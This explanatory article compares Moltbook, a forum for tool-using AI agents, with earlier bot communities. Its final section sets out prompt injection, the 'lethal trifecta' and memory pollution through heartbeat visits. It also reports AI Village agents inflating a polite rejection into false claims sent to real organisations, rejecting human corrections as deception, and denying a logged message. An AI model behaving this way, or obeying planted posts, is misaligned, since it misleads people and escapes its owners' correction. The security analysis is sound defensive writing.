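# Social networks for AI agents with real tools, compared with earlier bot-only communities

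## What a social network for AI agents is and how Moltbook works

Moltbook is an internet forum that reserves posting for AI programs and allows people only to read. Matt Schlicht, the founder of an AI start-up, launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it six weeks later. The site resembles the discussion site Reddit. Members write posts, comment on them, vote, and open topic forums called "submolts", such as m/todayilearned.

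A bot-only space is a forum, chat or simulated world where only programs may post. People have built such spaces for decades, and most of the older ones were text-only bot spaces, whose members can only write to the space itself. Many Moltbook members can also run commands on a computer, read their owners' mail or use stored passwords. Something they read on the forum can therefore lead to an outside effect, meaning a change beyond the forum, such as a deleted file, a sent email or a payment.

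Which of the risks and behaviours that people report from Moltbook come from its members' tools, and which had already appeared in text-only bot communities? What evidence can distinguish the two?

### Language models, agents and their files

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text by predicting what comes next. If someone asks it for a birthday message to an aunt, it writes the message, but a person still has to paste it into an email and send it.

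An agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop so that it can act over several steps. The model writes down an action, the software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, and the process repeats. An agent can look up the aunt's address, write the email and send it, and if the email bounces, it can search for a newer address. A tool is anything that lets an agent do more than write a reply. The tools here are the address book and the mailbox. The owner is the person who sets up the agent, gives it access and can switch it off. Here, the owner is the niece who connected her mailbox.

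Real cases are similar but involve more steps. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes an agent that received a voice message it could not read as text. The agent converted the recording to another audio format, found a key to OpenAI's paid service, and used it to get a transcript.

A skill is a downloadable set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. Willison quoted a Moltbook post about a skill for operating Android phones. According to the post, the agent's owner installed the skill and connected his phone, and the agent then opened Google Maps and scrolled through TikTok from a remote server.

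A heartbeat is a timer that periodically wakes an agent to work through a list of instructions without anyone asking. In one sample list in OpenClaw's documentation, the agent checks for urgent unread email every 30 minutes and for meetings that need preparation every two hours.

Memory files are text files that an agent writes and later rereads. They are necessary because the model retains nothing from one session to the next except what the software has saved to disk, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. If an owner asks the agent to remember which programming language she prefers, the agent writes a note that can shape its work weeks later. Notes about what the agent reads on a forum can also affect its later work.

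### OpenClaw

Most Moltbook members run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program for running a personal agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, after Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. After Anthropic complained about the similarity, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. Articles from those weeks may call the software Clawdbot, Moltbot or OpenClaw.

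OpenClaw usually runs on the owner's own computer or on a rented server. It sends text to an outside language model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and carries out the actions the model returns. The owner talks to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Signal or Telegram.

According to OpenClaw's security guide, the agent can run arbitrary shell commands (typed instructions that can start programs and change files), read and write files, use network services and, if the owner has connected WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* reports that it can also access browsers, email inboxes, Spotify playlists and smart-home controls. The article quotes the security company Palo Alto Networks as saying that OpenClaw needs access to passwords, browser history and every file on the system to work as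 designed.

By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval. It also runs them outside a sandbox, a sealed-off area that keeps a program from touching the rest of the computer, unless the owner turns one on. The developers describe the lack of approval prompts as a deliberate choice for a machine with a single trusted user, and they warn that "there is no 'perfectly secure' setup". Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, still left the sandbox off by default.

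The same guide also includes a restrictive configuration that blocks commands and file access, leaving the agent able to do little beyond messaging. Some owners buy a separate small computer for the agent, though Willison noted that they still connect it to their private email. Two Moltbook members that write alike can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

An owner also shapes how the agent writes, through several text files that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, one file holds operating instructions, another sets persona and tone, and a third describes the owner. All of this is already in the agent's context when it visits Moltbook.

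### Joining Moltbook

Willison recorded the procedure as it stood on 30 January 2026, two days after the launch. The owner does very little of it.

1. The owner sends the agent a message with a link to a file on Moltbook's site and asks it to follow the instructions there.
2. The agent installs the skill. It downloads four files, among them the main instructions and a separate list for return visits, and saves them in a folder on the owner's machine.
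3. The agent registers an account through Moltbook's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a site, and passes a claim link back to the owner.
4. The owner posts a claim message on X, formerly Twitter, which ties the agent to a person's account there.
5. The agent adds a Moltbook entry to its own heartbeat list, and from then on the timer brings it back.

An agent needs tools even to join Moltbook, because it registers, reads, posts and votes by running short commands in the same command line it can use for its owner's other work. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out that the site has no posting button for people. An owner can still tell an agent what to post, down to the exact words, so it is often unclear who wrote a given post.

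The entry in step 5 is a short instruction for the agent to fetch another file from Moltbook's site, follow it, and note the time of the visit in memory. Because the instructions for each visit are stored on Moltbook's server rather than the owner's machine, whoever controls the site can change them between visits without any owner installing or approving anything.

### How often an agent returns

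Published figures for the interval range from 30 minutes to more than four hours. They mostly describe different things.

OpenClaw's timer goes off every 30 minutes by default. With certain kinds of Anthropic login, the default is one hour, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. Each time the timer goes off, the software sends the model a standing instruction to read the heartbeat list and follow it strictly. If nothing on the list needs attention, the model replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards.

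The four-hour figure comes from the Moltbook entry on that list. In the version Willison copied, the entry applies only if at least four hours have passed since the agent last checked the site. An agent on default settings would wake 48 times a day and check Moltbook at most six times.

Schlicht said at the end of January that agents check Moltbook about every 30 minutes. He may have been thinking of OpenClaw's timer, which has the same interval. Agents would actually visit that often only if their owners wanted more frequent visits or if their version of the file set a shorter interval.

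Neither number is a hard limit. The four-hour rule is a line of text that the language model has to apply by comparing the times, so an agent could return early or late if the model makes a mistake. OpenClaw has a stricter format in which the software checks whether a task is due, but the entry Willison copied does not use it. Owners can lengthen the timer, restrict it to certain hours or turn it off. Doing so can save them money, because a single heartbeat can send the model about 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, of past conversation. They can also ask an agent to visit Moltbook at any time.

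A heartbeat normally runs in the agent's main session, the continuing conversation in which the owner gives it work, so what the agent reads on Moltbook can appear there alongside the owner's requests. According to the current documentation, OpenClaw does not send heartbeat results to any messaging channel by default, so an owner who has not changed that setting may not hear about a visit. Installations from January may have behaved differently, since OpenClaw's defaults have changed over time.

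### From launch to late 2026

According to Engadget, Schlicht told *The New York Times* that he wanted to give his own agent "a purpose that was more than just managing to-dos or answering emails". He named the agent Clawd Clawderberg and had it build a social network for other agents. He says he wrote none of the code himself.

The site went offline within days. On 31 January the news outlet 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent's account. Moltbook fixed the flaw, replaced every agent's API key (the password-like string that identifies its account) and reopened. According to Fortune (2026), the security company Wiz published its own report of exposed keys on 2 February. Later that month Moltbook introduced a test to keep people out. Agents must solve a lobster-themed arithmetic puzzle, written in garbled text, within a time limit that is easier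 for a language model to meet than for a person. A person can still pass the test by giving the puzzle to an AI.

Control of the forum and the software then changed hands. On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. On 10 March Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. A spokesperson said the purchase would give agents new ways to work for people and businesses.

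Meta has since described a far larger network. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that he expected billions of the company's Muse agents to get more done by working together. He wanted such a network "as quickly as possible", though it remained unclear what the collaboration would involve. Moltbook was still running in late 2026, under Meta's ownership.

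### Registered, verified and active agents

Reports of Moltbook's size vary by more than a factor of ten, partly because the site grew quickly and partly because "agents" can mean registered, verified, or active agents. A registered agent is any account on the site. A verified agent is one that a person has claimed through the message on X. An active agent is one that posts or comments.

| Date | Agents | Posts and comments |
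| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 January 2026 | 32,912 on the site's counter | 3,130 posts, 22,046 comments |
| Early February 2026 | more than 1 million on the site | 185,000 posts, 1.4 million comments |
| 6 June 2026 | 2,895,874 registered, of which 206,839 verified | no figure |
| 7 October 2026 (date of the study) | about 185,000 active | over 4 million posts, 19 million comments |

The January figures come from Willison's screenshot and the February ones from Engadget. Those early totals are a poor guide to how many people took part. Data that Wiz found in February tied 1.5 million registered agents to only 17,000 owners, about 88 agents each. By June, according to the site's own numbers, people had claimed roughly one in fourteen registered agents.

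The active count comes from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a large-scale analysis of the forum's posts and comments. It is close to the June figure for verified agents, but the two may not cover the same accounts or the same period. Dividing the totals gives about 124 posts and comments per active agent. Few agents are likely to be near that average, because Garcia and colleagues found that activity was heavy-tailed, with a small share of the accounts producing a large share of the text. None of these counts measures how many members can run commands, read mail or spend money.

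## What earlier bot communities and chatbot conversations did

When Moltbook opened, people had been connecting chat programs to one another for more than fifty years. If a behaviour appeared among programs that could only produce text, it does not depend on tools.

### PARRY and DOCTOR, 1972

On 18 September 1972, two chatbots talked to each other over the computer network that grew into the internet. PARRY, Kenneth Colby's imitation of a paranoid patient, ran at Stanford's AI laboratory. DOCTOR, which imitated a therapist, ran at the research company BBN. *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (Cerf, 1973) contains the whole exchange.

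DOCTOR was a version of ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. According to *PARRY Parries Again* (Shrager, 2026), it descended from a rewrite by Bernie Cosell rather than from Weizenbaum's own program. ELIZA-style programs rearrange the other party's words and return them, often as a question. This method is easiest to see when it fails, as when DOCTOR responded to PARRY's line "It's clear to me if not to you" with "Do you think its likely that not to I?"

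PARRY's lines often returned to horse racing and crooked bookmakers, and "I went to the races" appears six times. The program did keep some record of the conversation's mood. A 1974 copy, which hobbyists got running again in April 2026, prompts its operator to choose a weak, mild or strong version and offers to display its "emotion variables". Both programs could only print text, so DOCTOR had no way to collect the $399.29 it billed in its last line.

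Nobody claimed much for the exchange. Cerf offered it "for your entertainment", and the comments in the transcript are jokes about a patient paranoid and a greedy doctor. Still, readers can easily read weariness into PARRY's later lines about having to answer the same questions repeatedly.

### Reddit's simulators, 2015 and 2019

The earlier bot community closest in form to Moltbook is r/SubredditSimulator, a Reddit forum (a "subreddit") where only bots could post. A Reddit administrator known as Deimorz launched it on 6 June 2015, according to Know Your Meme's *Subreddit Simulator*, and it had more than 250 bots by September. Each bot represented one human subreddit and wrote text based on that subreddit's posts.

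The bots used Markov chains. A Markov chain built from a body of text records which words tend to follow which others. The program picks a starting word, then a likely next word, and so on. Because each choice depends only on the last few words, the sentence soon loses coherence. For example, the bot for r/trees produced "garlic bread is one of the songs tomorrow", which is meaningless even though each word plausibly follows the one before it.

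The bots also followed a fixed schedule. In August 2015, a new post appeared at 58 minutes past every hour and a new comment every three minutes, according to The Daily Dot's *Behold the recursive weirdness of a subreddit made entirely of bots* (2015). Another program removed anything a person tried to post, and people discussed the bots' output in a separate forum. The bots kept no memory of earlier threads, and the reporter noted that they replied to one another without really interacting.

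The bots could still sound hostile. In the launch week, Vice's *Even the Bots on This Reddit Simulator Are Full of Hate Today* found the forum full of posts mocking fat people and attacking Ellen Pao, then Reddit's chief executive. The bots were recombining the words of human users, who were posting the same things that week, so hostile source text is enough to make a bot forum hostile.

Deimorz wrote in the notes to the published *SubredditSimulator* code that he had deliberately made it hard to run, because such bots could annoy people elsewhere (Deimos, 2015). One bot's post still reached 9Gag, a site that reposts material from other sites, and confused commenters there. 9Gag's software had copied the post automatically, without the bot doing anything outside Reddit.

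In 2019 a user called disumbrationist built a successor, r/SubSimulatorGPT2, with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The creator further trained a copy of the model on up to about 500,000 comments from each forum it was to imitate, and eventually covered 130 forums. To produce a reply, the software fed the model the original post and the comment above, so each bot's reply now affected the next. The text became less coherent deeper in a thread, and nothing carried over from one thread to another. As before, the bots could act only within the forum.

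Synced's *Chatbots, AI Generated Fake Faces & Carbon Footprints* (2019) repeated The Verge's verdict that chatbots were "finally getting good", or at least entertaining. Engadget's *This AI-powered subreddit has been simulating the real thing for years* (2019) mistakenly described the older forum, r/SubredditSimulator, as the work of neural networks, although it ran on word statistics. Astral Codex Ten argues that r/SubredditSimulator proved long ago that AIs could reproduce Reddit almost perfectly when put in a similar setting. That fairly describes the 2019 forum at its best, but the 2015 bots reproduced Reddit's vocabulary without following a conversation.

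### The town of Smallville, 2023

Neither Reddit forum gave its bots a past. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) at Stanford and Google tried to give their characters one. They built a small game town called Smallville with 25 characters, whose words and actions came from the language model behind ChatGPT. Each character started with a paragraph of description. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy, loves his family and knows the couple next door.

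At that time, a language model could take in much less text at once than a character's full history. It also repeated itself when it had no history or plan. When the researchers asked it at intervals what a student named Klaus should do next, it had him eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. They built three additions around the model to deal with these problems.

1. **Memory.** The software keeps a list, in ordinary English, of everything a character perceives, such as "The refrigerator is empty". Before the character acts, the software scores every entry and passes the highest-scoring ones to the model.
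2. **Reflection.** Two or three times a game day, the model draws broader conclusions from recent entries, and the software adds them to the list. This happens whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150.
3. **Planning.** The model writes the day's plan in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. As the day goes on, the software keeps asking it whether something the character has just seen calls for a change.

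The score for a memory is a plain sum:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The software first rescales each term to run from 0 to 1. Recency falls by half a percent for every game hour since the software last retrieved the entry, so before rescaling it is about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The model rates each event's importance from 1 to 10, and it gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation.

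Reflection changed what the characters said about one another. Klaus was asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with. Without reflection, he named Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. With reflection, he named Maria, because his stored conclusions included that they both cared about research.

All the characters' actions stayed inside the game. One of the paper's sample actions is "Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails". The software turned that sentence into small pictures above her head and wasn't connected to a mailbox.

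Park and colleagues tested the design by interviewing the characters. One hundred people compared answers from the full system, three reduced versions and paid workers who played the same characters, and ranked them by believability. The researchers converted the rankings to ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video-game players, where a higher number means more wins.

| Who answered | Rating |
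| --- | --- |
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Paid human workers | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

The gap between the bottom two was not statistically significant. The full system's lead over the human workers is less impressive than it looks, because they were ordinary online workers with one character each, and the researchers did not intend them to represent the best human performance. The comparison between versions of the software is more reliable, and it shows that stored experience makes a character more convincing. This is relevant to how people read agents with memory files.

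The team then let the town run for two game days. At the start, only Isabella knew about her plan for a Valentine's Day party, and only Sam knew that he was running for mayor. By the end, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party and eight knew about Sam. The researchers checked each claim against the stored conversations and found that none was invented. Of the 300 possible pairs of characters, about 50 knew each other at the start (16.7%) and 222 at the end (74%).

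Twelve characters heard about the party from Isabella or someone else, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had never put the party in their plans. The researchers had supplied Isabella's wish for a party and Maria's crush on Klaus, but the characters did the inviting and decorating themselves, and Maria decided on her own to ask Klaus along.

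The characters sometimes failed in odd ways. Some walked into an occupied one-person bathroom, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually hold several people, and others went to the bar for lunch. Isabella accepted nearly every suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and later said she was very interested in literature. The researchers suspected that training the model to be helpful had made the characters too agreeable. They also warned that a carefully written conversation might convince a character of something that had never happened. The simulation cost thousands of dollars and took several days to run.

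Park and colleagues explain in a footnote that phrases about characters "going" somewhere are shorthand and do not imply human-like agency. Later simulations have had more dramatic events. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, the company Emergence AI ran ten agents in five parallel worlds in May 2026, and in one of them agents burned down a police station (simulated, like Isabella's email) before the whole population died out.

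### Chirper, 2023

One research team ran Smallville, which had 25 characters. Chirper, which opened in April 2023, let anyone add a bot to a social network modelled on Twitter. A person wrote a short description of a character and watched what its account did. The site had more than 45,000 accounts within a few months, all running on ChatGPT, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). Chirper later used several models.

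At each turn the software prompted the model to choose from a fixed list of actions: post, reply, like, dislike, follow, unfollow, look through other posts or search the web. Each bot also had a memory of its earlier posts and actions. Web search is a tool, so Chirper was not quite text-only. But the search only brought text in, and none of the actions let a bot change anything outside Chirper.

Two research teams measured Chirper over roughly the same year, but their totals differ greatly. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 active bots. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, began with about 70,000 bots and more than 140 million posts, then selected active English-language accounts and original posts, which left about 20,000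 bots and 1.5 million posts. By the initial count, Chirper's bots wrote about six times as much in one year as the 23 million posts and comments that Garcia and colleagues counted on Moltbook, so Moltbook's volume of machine-written text is not unusual.

The bots changed as they interacted. Hashemi and Macy found that the bots' posts grew less like the descriptions their creators had written, and that bots that followed each other grew more alike. Bots that followed each other also grew more alike among the 4,805 that had never had a description. Fadaei and colleagues scored each bot's weekly posts from 0 to 100 for how masculine or feminine the language was. Bots tended to follow others with similar scores, and their own scores also shifted towards those of the accounts they followed.

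Both findings resemble patterns in human social networks, though the mechanism may be simpler. A language model's output depends on the text it has just received, so a bot that keeps reading similar posts will probably write similar ones. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive and do not claim to have shown what caused the change.

They also found a good deal of hostility: 31% of the bots wrote at least one post that Google's automatic toxicity score rated as toxic. "Humans" was the seventh most popular topic, with tags ranging from #KillAllHumans to #SaveHumanity. Posts about humans contained more anger and disgust than average, but also more optimism. These bots were posting threats against humanity three years before Moltbook, though they could not have carried them out.

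Toxic accounts on Chirper were less likely to connect with each other than those on human Twitter. On a scale where 0 means that toxic accounts connect with each other no more than chance would predict, Chirper scored 0.064, while two human networks scored 0.125 and 0.150. Chirper also had an unusual number of accounts with between 10 and 25 connections, a pattern that researchers studying human platforms have taken as a sign of automated following.

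*Analyzing Character and Consciousness in AI-Generated Social Content* (2023) tested individual Chirper bots in several ways. In one test, the tester wrote "I'm feeling nervous" and checked the response against five criteria, including empathy, validation and personalisation. A bot had to meet all five to pass, and the bot in the worked example failed on personalisation. This kind of test can distinguish a helpful reply from a generic one, but it probably reveals little about consciousness, because ChatGPT had been trained to produce sympathetic replies.

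### Act I and the Infinite Backrooms, 2024

In 2024 people began to put different companies' models in the same conversation. Act I was a Discord group chat whose members included Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and several invented characters. Its organiser, who goes by ampdot, described it in *Act I*, a funding appeal on Manifund. The bots could answer at the same time, start conversations and choose whom to address. They read whatever the people and bots in a channel wrote, but the software did not carry history between channels.

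According to ampdot, habits spread between the bots. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused a request, others began refusing too, though some bots got better at resisting this pattern after seeing it. Some adopted another bot's personality. Several bots running on Claude Opus began to write as though they were a single collective, although they had different names and nobody had told them they shared a model. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* also describes an episode in which the bots tried to stage a revolution, backed down and tried to cover up the evidence.

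All this happened in text chat, with no other tools. The examples are weak evidence of how often such things happen, because they come from a fundraising appeal, the organiser picked them for being interesting, and there are no counts of the conversations in which nothing similar happened.

People took part as well. By ampdot's own account, three or four people were in the chat on a typical day, for hours at a time, and the AIs were not left talking to each other in unattended loops. Any of those people could have started or encouraged the behaviour that outsiders later credited to the bots. Fanatical Futurist's *AI agents supported and bullied one another then created their own proto-culture* (2024), for example, reported that the bots had developed social habits "with minimal human supervision".

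In 2024, Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, created the Infinite Backrooms by connecting two copies of Claude 3 Opus, letting them talk without a person taking part, and publishing the results. He asked them to explore their curiosity through an imaginary command line. One copy would type a command and the other would make up the computer's output, but no program ever ran. The text looks much like the log of a working agent, so a reader can't tell from it alone whether a command did anything.

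### Truth Terminal, AI Village and the vending machine

Three projects reached beyond their own conversations before Moltbook existed.

Truth Terminal, another of Ayrey's projects, was an X account with posts written by a language model. In 2024 it promoted a joke religion about a goat that had come out of the Infinite Backrooms. Somebody then created a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke) on the same theme, and the account's human followers bought it. Fanatical Futurist wrote that the bots had "pumped" the coin to more than $650 million. It mentioned the figure in passing, without a source, and a coin's total value is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins, which can be far more than buyers have paid. The wording also leaves out the people who decided to create the coin and spend money on it. Truth Terminal is evidence that a bot with enough human followers can have a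 financial effect without a payment tool.

AI Village gave agents their own tools. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI can do, started it in 2025 with four agents running two hours a day. Kozobarich, an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has since grown to 27 agents and eight hours a day. Each agent has a virtual computer, a memory file and access to email, Google Docs and a group chat. The organisers usually set a shared goal for one to three weeks, such as opening an online shop or reducing global poverty.

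Each session starts with a prompt that contains the agent's identity, goal, tools, recent chat and memory file. After 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, the agent decides what to add to the memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent writes a summary and works from that. Kozobarich found that the summaries tended to keep conclusions but drop the doubts attached to them, so a note that something "has been resolved" may remain long after the reasons for believing it are gone.

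During the poverty project, the agents built a web tool to help people check which benefits they could claim, and wrote to charities about it. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably an automatic one. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful, with a note to include it in future messages. By the end they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%.

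A false memory in Smallville would have misled other characters in a game, whereas this false claim reached people at real organisations because the agents had email accounts. The claim grew because agents repeatedly summarised it and treated one another's notes as evidence, which could also have happened in a text-only space.

Human correction did not always help. On another occasion, the agents spent a day looking for a document they had made up. When people told them it did not exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them, and a history of the Village later praised their decision to trust their own experience. In a game involving secret sabotage, one agent announced in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. It was confident enough in its denial that other agents began to doubt the message, even after one of them had produced the timestamped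 log.

Big plans could also fail because they grew too large. When the organisers offered a way to hire people for physical tasks, the agents took five minutes to expand a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard, praising each addition as brilliant.

AI Village is still more sheltered than Moltbook. The organisers choose the members, set the hours and can step in. During a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents had rules against contacting people unprompted. The agents use accounts set up for the project, not somebody's private mailbox. Kozobarich describes AI Village as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment, so it can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

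In Anthropic's shop experiment, an agent called Claudius, a version of Claude, ran a small vending business in the company's office and took requests from staff. Anthropic later added an overseer called Cash, which ran on the same kind of model, to keep Claudius on task. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic says staff would sometimes wake up to find that the two had been "dreamily chatting all night" about subjects such as "eternal transcendence". Copies of Claude also drift towards such subjects in plain conversation, so the shop's tools probably did little to cause this.

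### The systems compared

The table below compares these systems on five properties. "Strangers' text" means text from people or bots the operator has not chosen, which excludes training material because the operator selects it beforehand. "Memory" means a record that lasts beyond a single conversation. "Tools" includes only real tools, so a simulated coffee machine does not count. "An owner's credentials" means passwords or keys to the private accounts of the person an agent works for. "Unattended" means the system can continue without a person approving each step.

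Each of the five properties already existed when Moltbook opened, if one counts personal agents that worked alone. Chirper had already combined strangers' text, memory and unattended operation on a large scale, and AI Village had added a full set of tools. Moltbook differed most clearly in the credentials column, because it put agents with access to their owners' private accounts into a forum with thousands of strangers' agents. The last row describes a typical OpenClaw installation, without the restrictions an owner can add.

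| System | Reads strangers' text | Keeps memory | Has tools | Holds an owner's credentials | Runs unattended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PARRY and DOCTOR (1972) | No | No, only a mood within the session | No | No | For one short session |
| r/SubredditSimulator (2015) | No | No | No | No | Yes, on a timer |
| r/SubSimulatorGPT2 (2019) | No | No | No | No | Yes, on a timer |
| Smallville (2023) | No | Yes | No, only game objects | No | Yes, for two game days |
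| Chirper (2023) | Yes | Yes | Web search only | No | Yes |
| Act I (2024) | No, members by invitation | No, only within a channel | No | No | No |
| Infinite Backrooms (2024) | No | No | No, only an imaginary command line | No | Yes |
| Truth Terminal (2024) | Yes, on X | Unclear | Posting on X | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Village (from 2025) | Yes, by email and on the web | Yes | Yes | No, project accounts | Partly, in set hours with organisers watching |
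| Claudius and Cash (2025) | Mostly staff requests | Yes | Yes, to run the shop | No, a company project | Yes, including overnight |
| Moltbook (2026) | Yes | Yes | Often | Often | Yes, through the heartbeat |

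## Outside effects: what changes when a post can lead to an action

An agent's access to its owner's passwords matters to this comparison only if something on the forum can lead the agent to use them. An outside effect is a change beyond the forum, and it counts as an effect of Moltbook only if it would not have happened without something posted there. That excludes the fees for running a model, which owners pay whatever their agents write, and work an agent would have done for its owner anyway.

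### Through a reader or through a tool

A post can change things outside the forum through the people who read it. Moltbook's posts are public and searchable, and *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a study of its communities, notes that these posts may shape which ideas circulate among people. This can happen with any bot-only space that people can read. Posts by Truth Terminal, the X account with a joke religion, led people to buy a cryptocurrency in the same way.

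An agent can also use a tool to make the change itself. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, said one of its advantages over ChatGPT is that it "actually lives in your laptop so it can DO stuff".

A human reader has to believe a post, decide to act on it and then act, and can stop at any point. An agent with a tool can act on the post without a person's consent unless its owner has set up an approval step, and OpenClaw has none by default.

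Some cases use both routes. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained with one another and settled who would give what to whom. Anthropic had promised that the trades would be real, so the employees then handed over the goods.

Posts can also have outside effects more slowly, through training data. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts that agents will coordinate their posts to influence future models, knowing that companies will train on the forum's text, according to Platformer. This would require only the ability to post, so the prediction applies equally to older bot forums.

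### From a post to a changed file

Suppose an agent posts on Moltbook that it now writes a one-page briefing before each of its owner's meetings and saves it in a folder. The post is harmless and contains no requests. A second agent, which works for a sales manager and runs on OpenClaw's default settings, reads it.

1. **The timer goes off.** OpenClaw sends the model its standing instruction to work through the heartbeat list. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the instruction arrives as a user message, which is also how the manager's own requests arrive.
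2. **The agent fetches the page.** The model finds the Moltbook entry on the list and writes a command to download new posts. The software runs the command.
3. **The post enters the model's input.** The input already contains the agent's instructions and a description of the manager. Because a heartbeat runs in the main session, it also contains her recent messages, perhaps including one about a client meeting on Thursday.
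4. **The model writes what comes next.** It may write a comment praising the idea, or a command that creates a briefing for Thursday.
5. **The software carries out the command.** A new file appears on the manager's disk.
6. **The agent finishes.** It may add a line about briefings to its memory file. If it then sends only the standard acknowledgement, the manager hears nothing about the visit.

Text-only spaces lack step 5. Chirper had a version of the first four steps, but the software could change only Chirper itself, whatever the model output.

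The model may be identical in both kinds of space. At step 4 it produces text, either a comment or a command, and the surrounding software determines what that text can do. The two copies of Claude in the Infinite Backrooms also wrote commands, but no software ran them.

In step 3, agents use the forum alongside their work for their owners. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) stresses that the forum's members also work as personal assistants and coding agents, unlike the characters of Smallville. It compares them to programmers who visit the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow alongside their work, and calls their participation discretionary. That term overstates how much choice an agent has when it follows a checklist on a timer.

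An agent can repeat these steps very often. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers gave their agents a seven-step Moltbook routine that began with checking notifications and replying to comments, and scheduled it every 20 minutes. Each agent completed about 400 sessions in a week. The four-hour rule in Moltbook's own checklist would allow at most 42 sessions in that time.

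OpenClaw has an optional setting that starts each heartbeat in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation. This setting would keep the manager's message about Thursday out of step 3 but would not stop the software from carrying out commands at step 5.

An agent can also act on something long after reading it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks its owner's email in the background. One message, apparently from a colleague, recommends a particular version of some software. The owner never reads the message. Days later she asks the agent to install that software, and it picks the recommended version because the advice is now in its memory.

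Nobody in this example planted a command, and the agent did only what its owner asked. If it had looked up the answer while she waited, it would probably have shown her the source of the advice. Once the advice is in memory, the agent presents it as its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call this loss of origin "source laundering", and they reproduced each step, from post to memory to later advice, on a private copy of Moltbook.

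### The lethal trifecta

Someone can use the same path on purpose. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Willison, who coined the term, set out the conditions for one kind of attack in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data, such as a mailbox;
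- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text that an attacker could have written;
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

The attack works because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, including both the owner's request to summarise a web page and the text of that page. The model can't reliably tell which instructions it should follow. If the page contains an instruction to email the owner's private data to a stranger, Willison estimates there is "a very good chance" that the model will do it. He can't be more exact because the same model may respond differently to the same text.

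Joining Moltbook gives an agent two of the three elements, since members read strangers' posts and can publish replies that anyone can see. Chirper's bots had the same two, but they had no private data to steal. A Moltbook member with access to its owner's mailbox has all three. An attacker could get that agent to post a password in a public comment, without needing it to send an email.

This kind of attack is older than Moltbook. By June 2025 Willison could list more than a dozen affected products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding assistant GitLab Duo. The companies usually fixed their products by blocking the route through which stolen data could be sent out. OpenClaw owners combine tools of their own choosing, so no single company can do that for them. Willison also distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because that rate counts as a failure in web security.

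The trifecta describes theft, but many outside effects involve none, such as when an agent deletes a folder. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, covers more of these cases. Its three properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to "change state or communicate externally". Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it.

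In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of "change state". But Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe if the agent had no private data. Willison soon added a correction to his post, explaining that this combination can still do harm. For example, a stranger's planted post could get an agent with no secrets to wreck a document it shares with other people.

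The security blog mbgsec (2025) asked whether "state" in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* included an agent's internal state, such as its memory. It guessed that Meta meant only changes to things outside the agent, but expected internal state to become crucial for agents that keep lasting notes.

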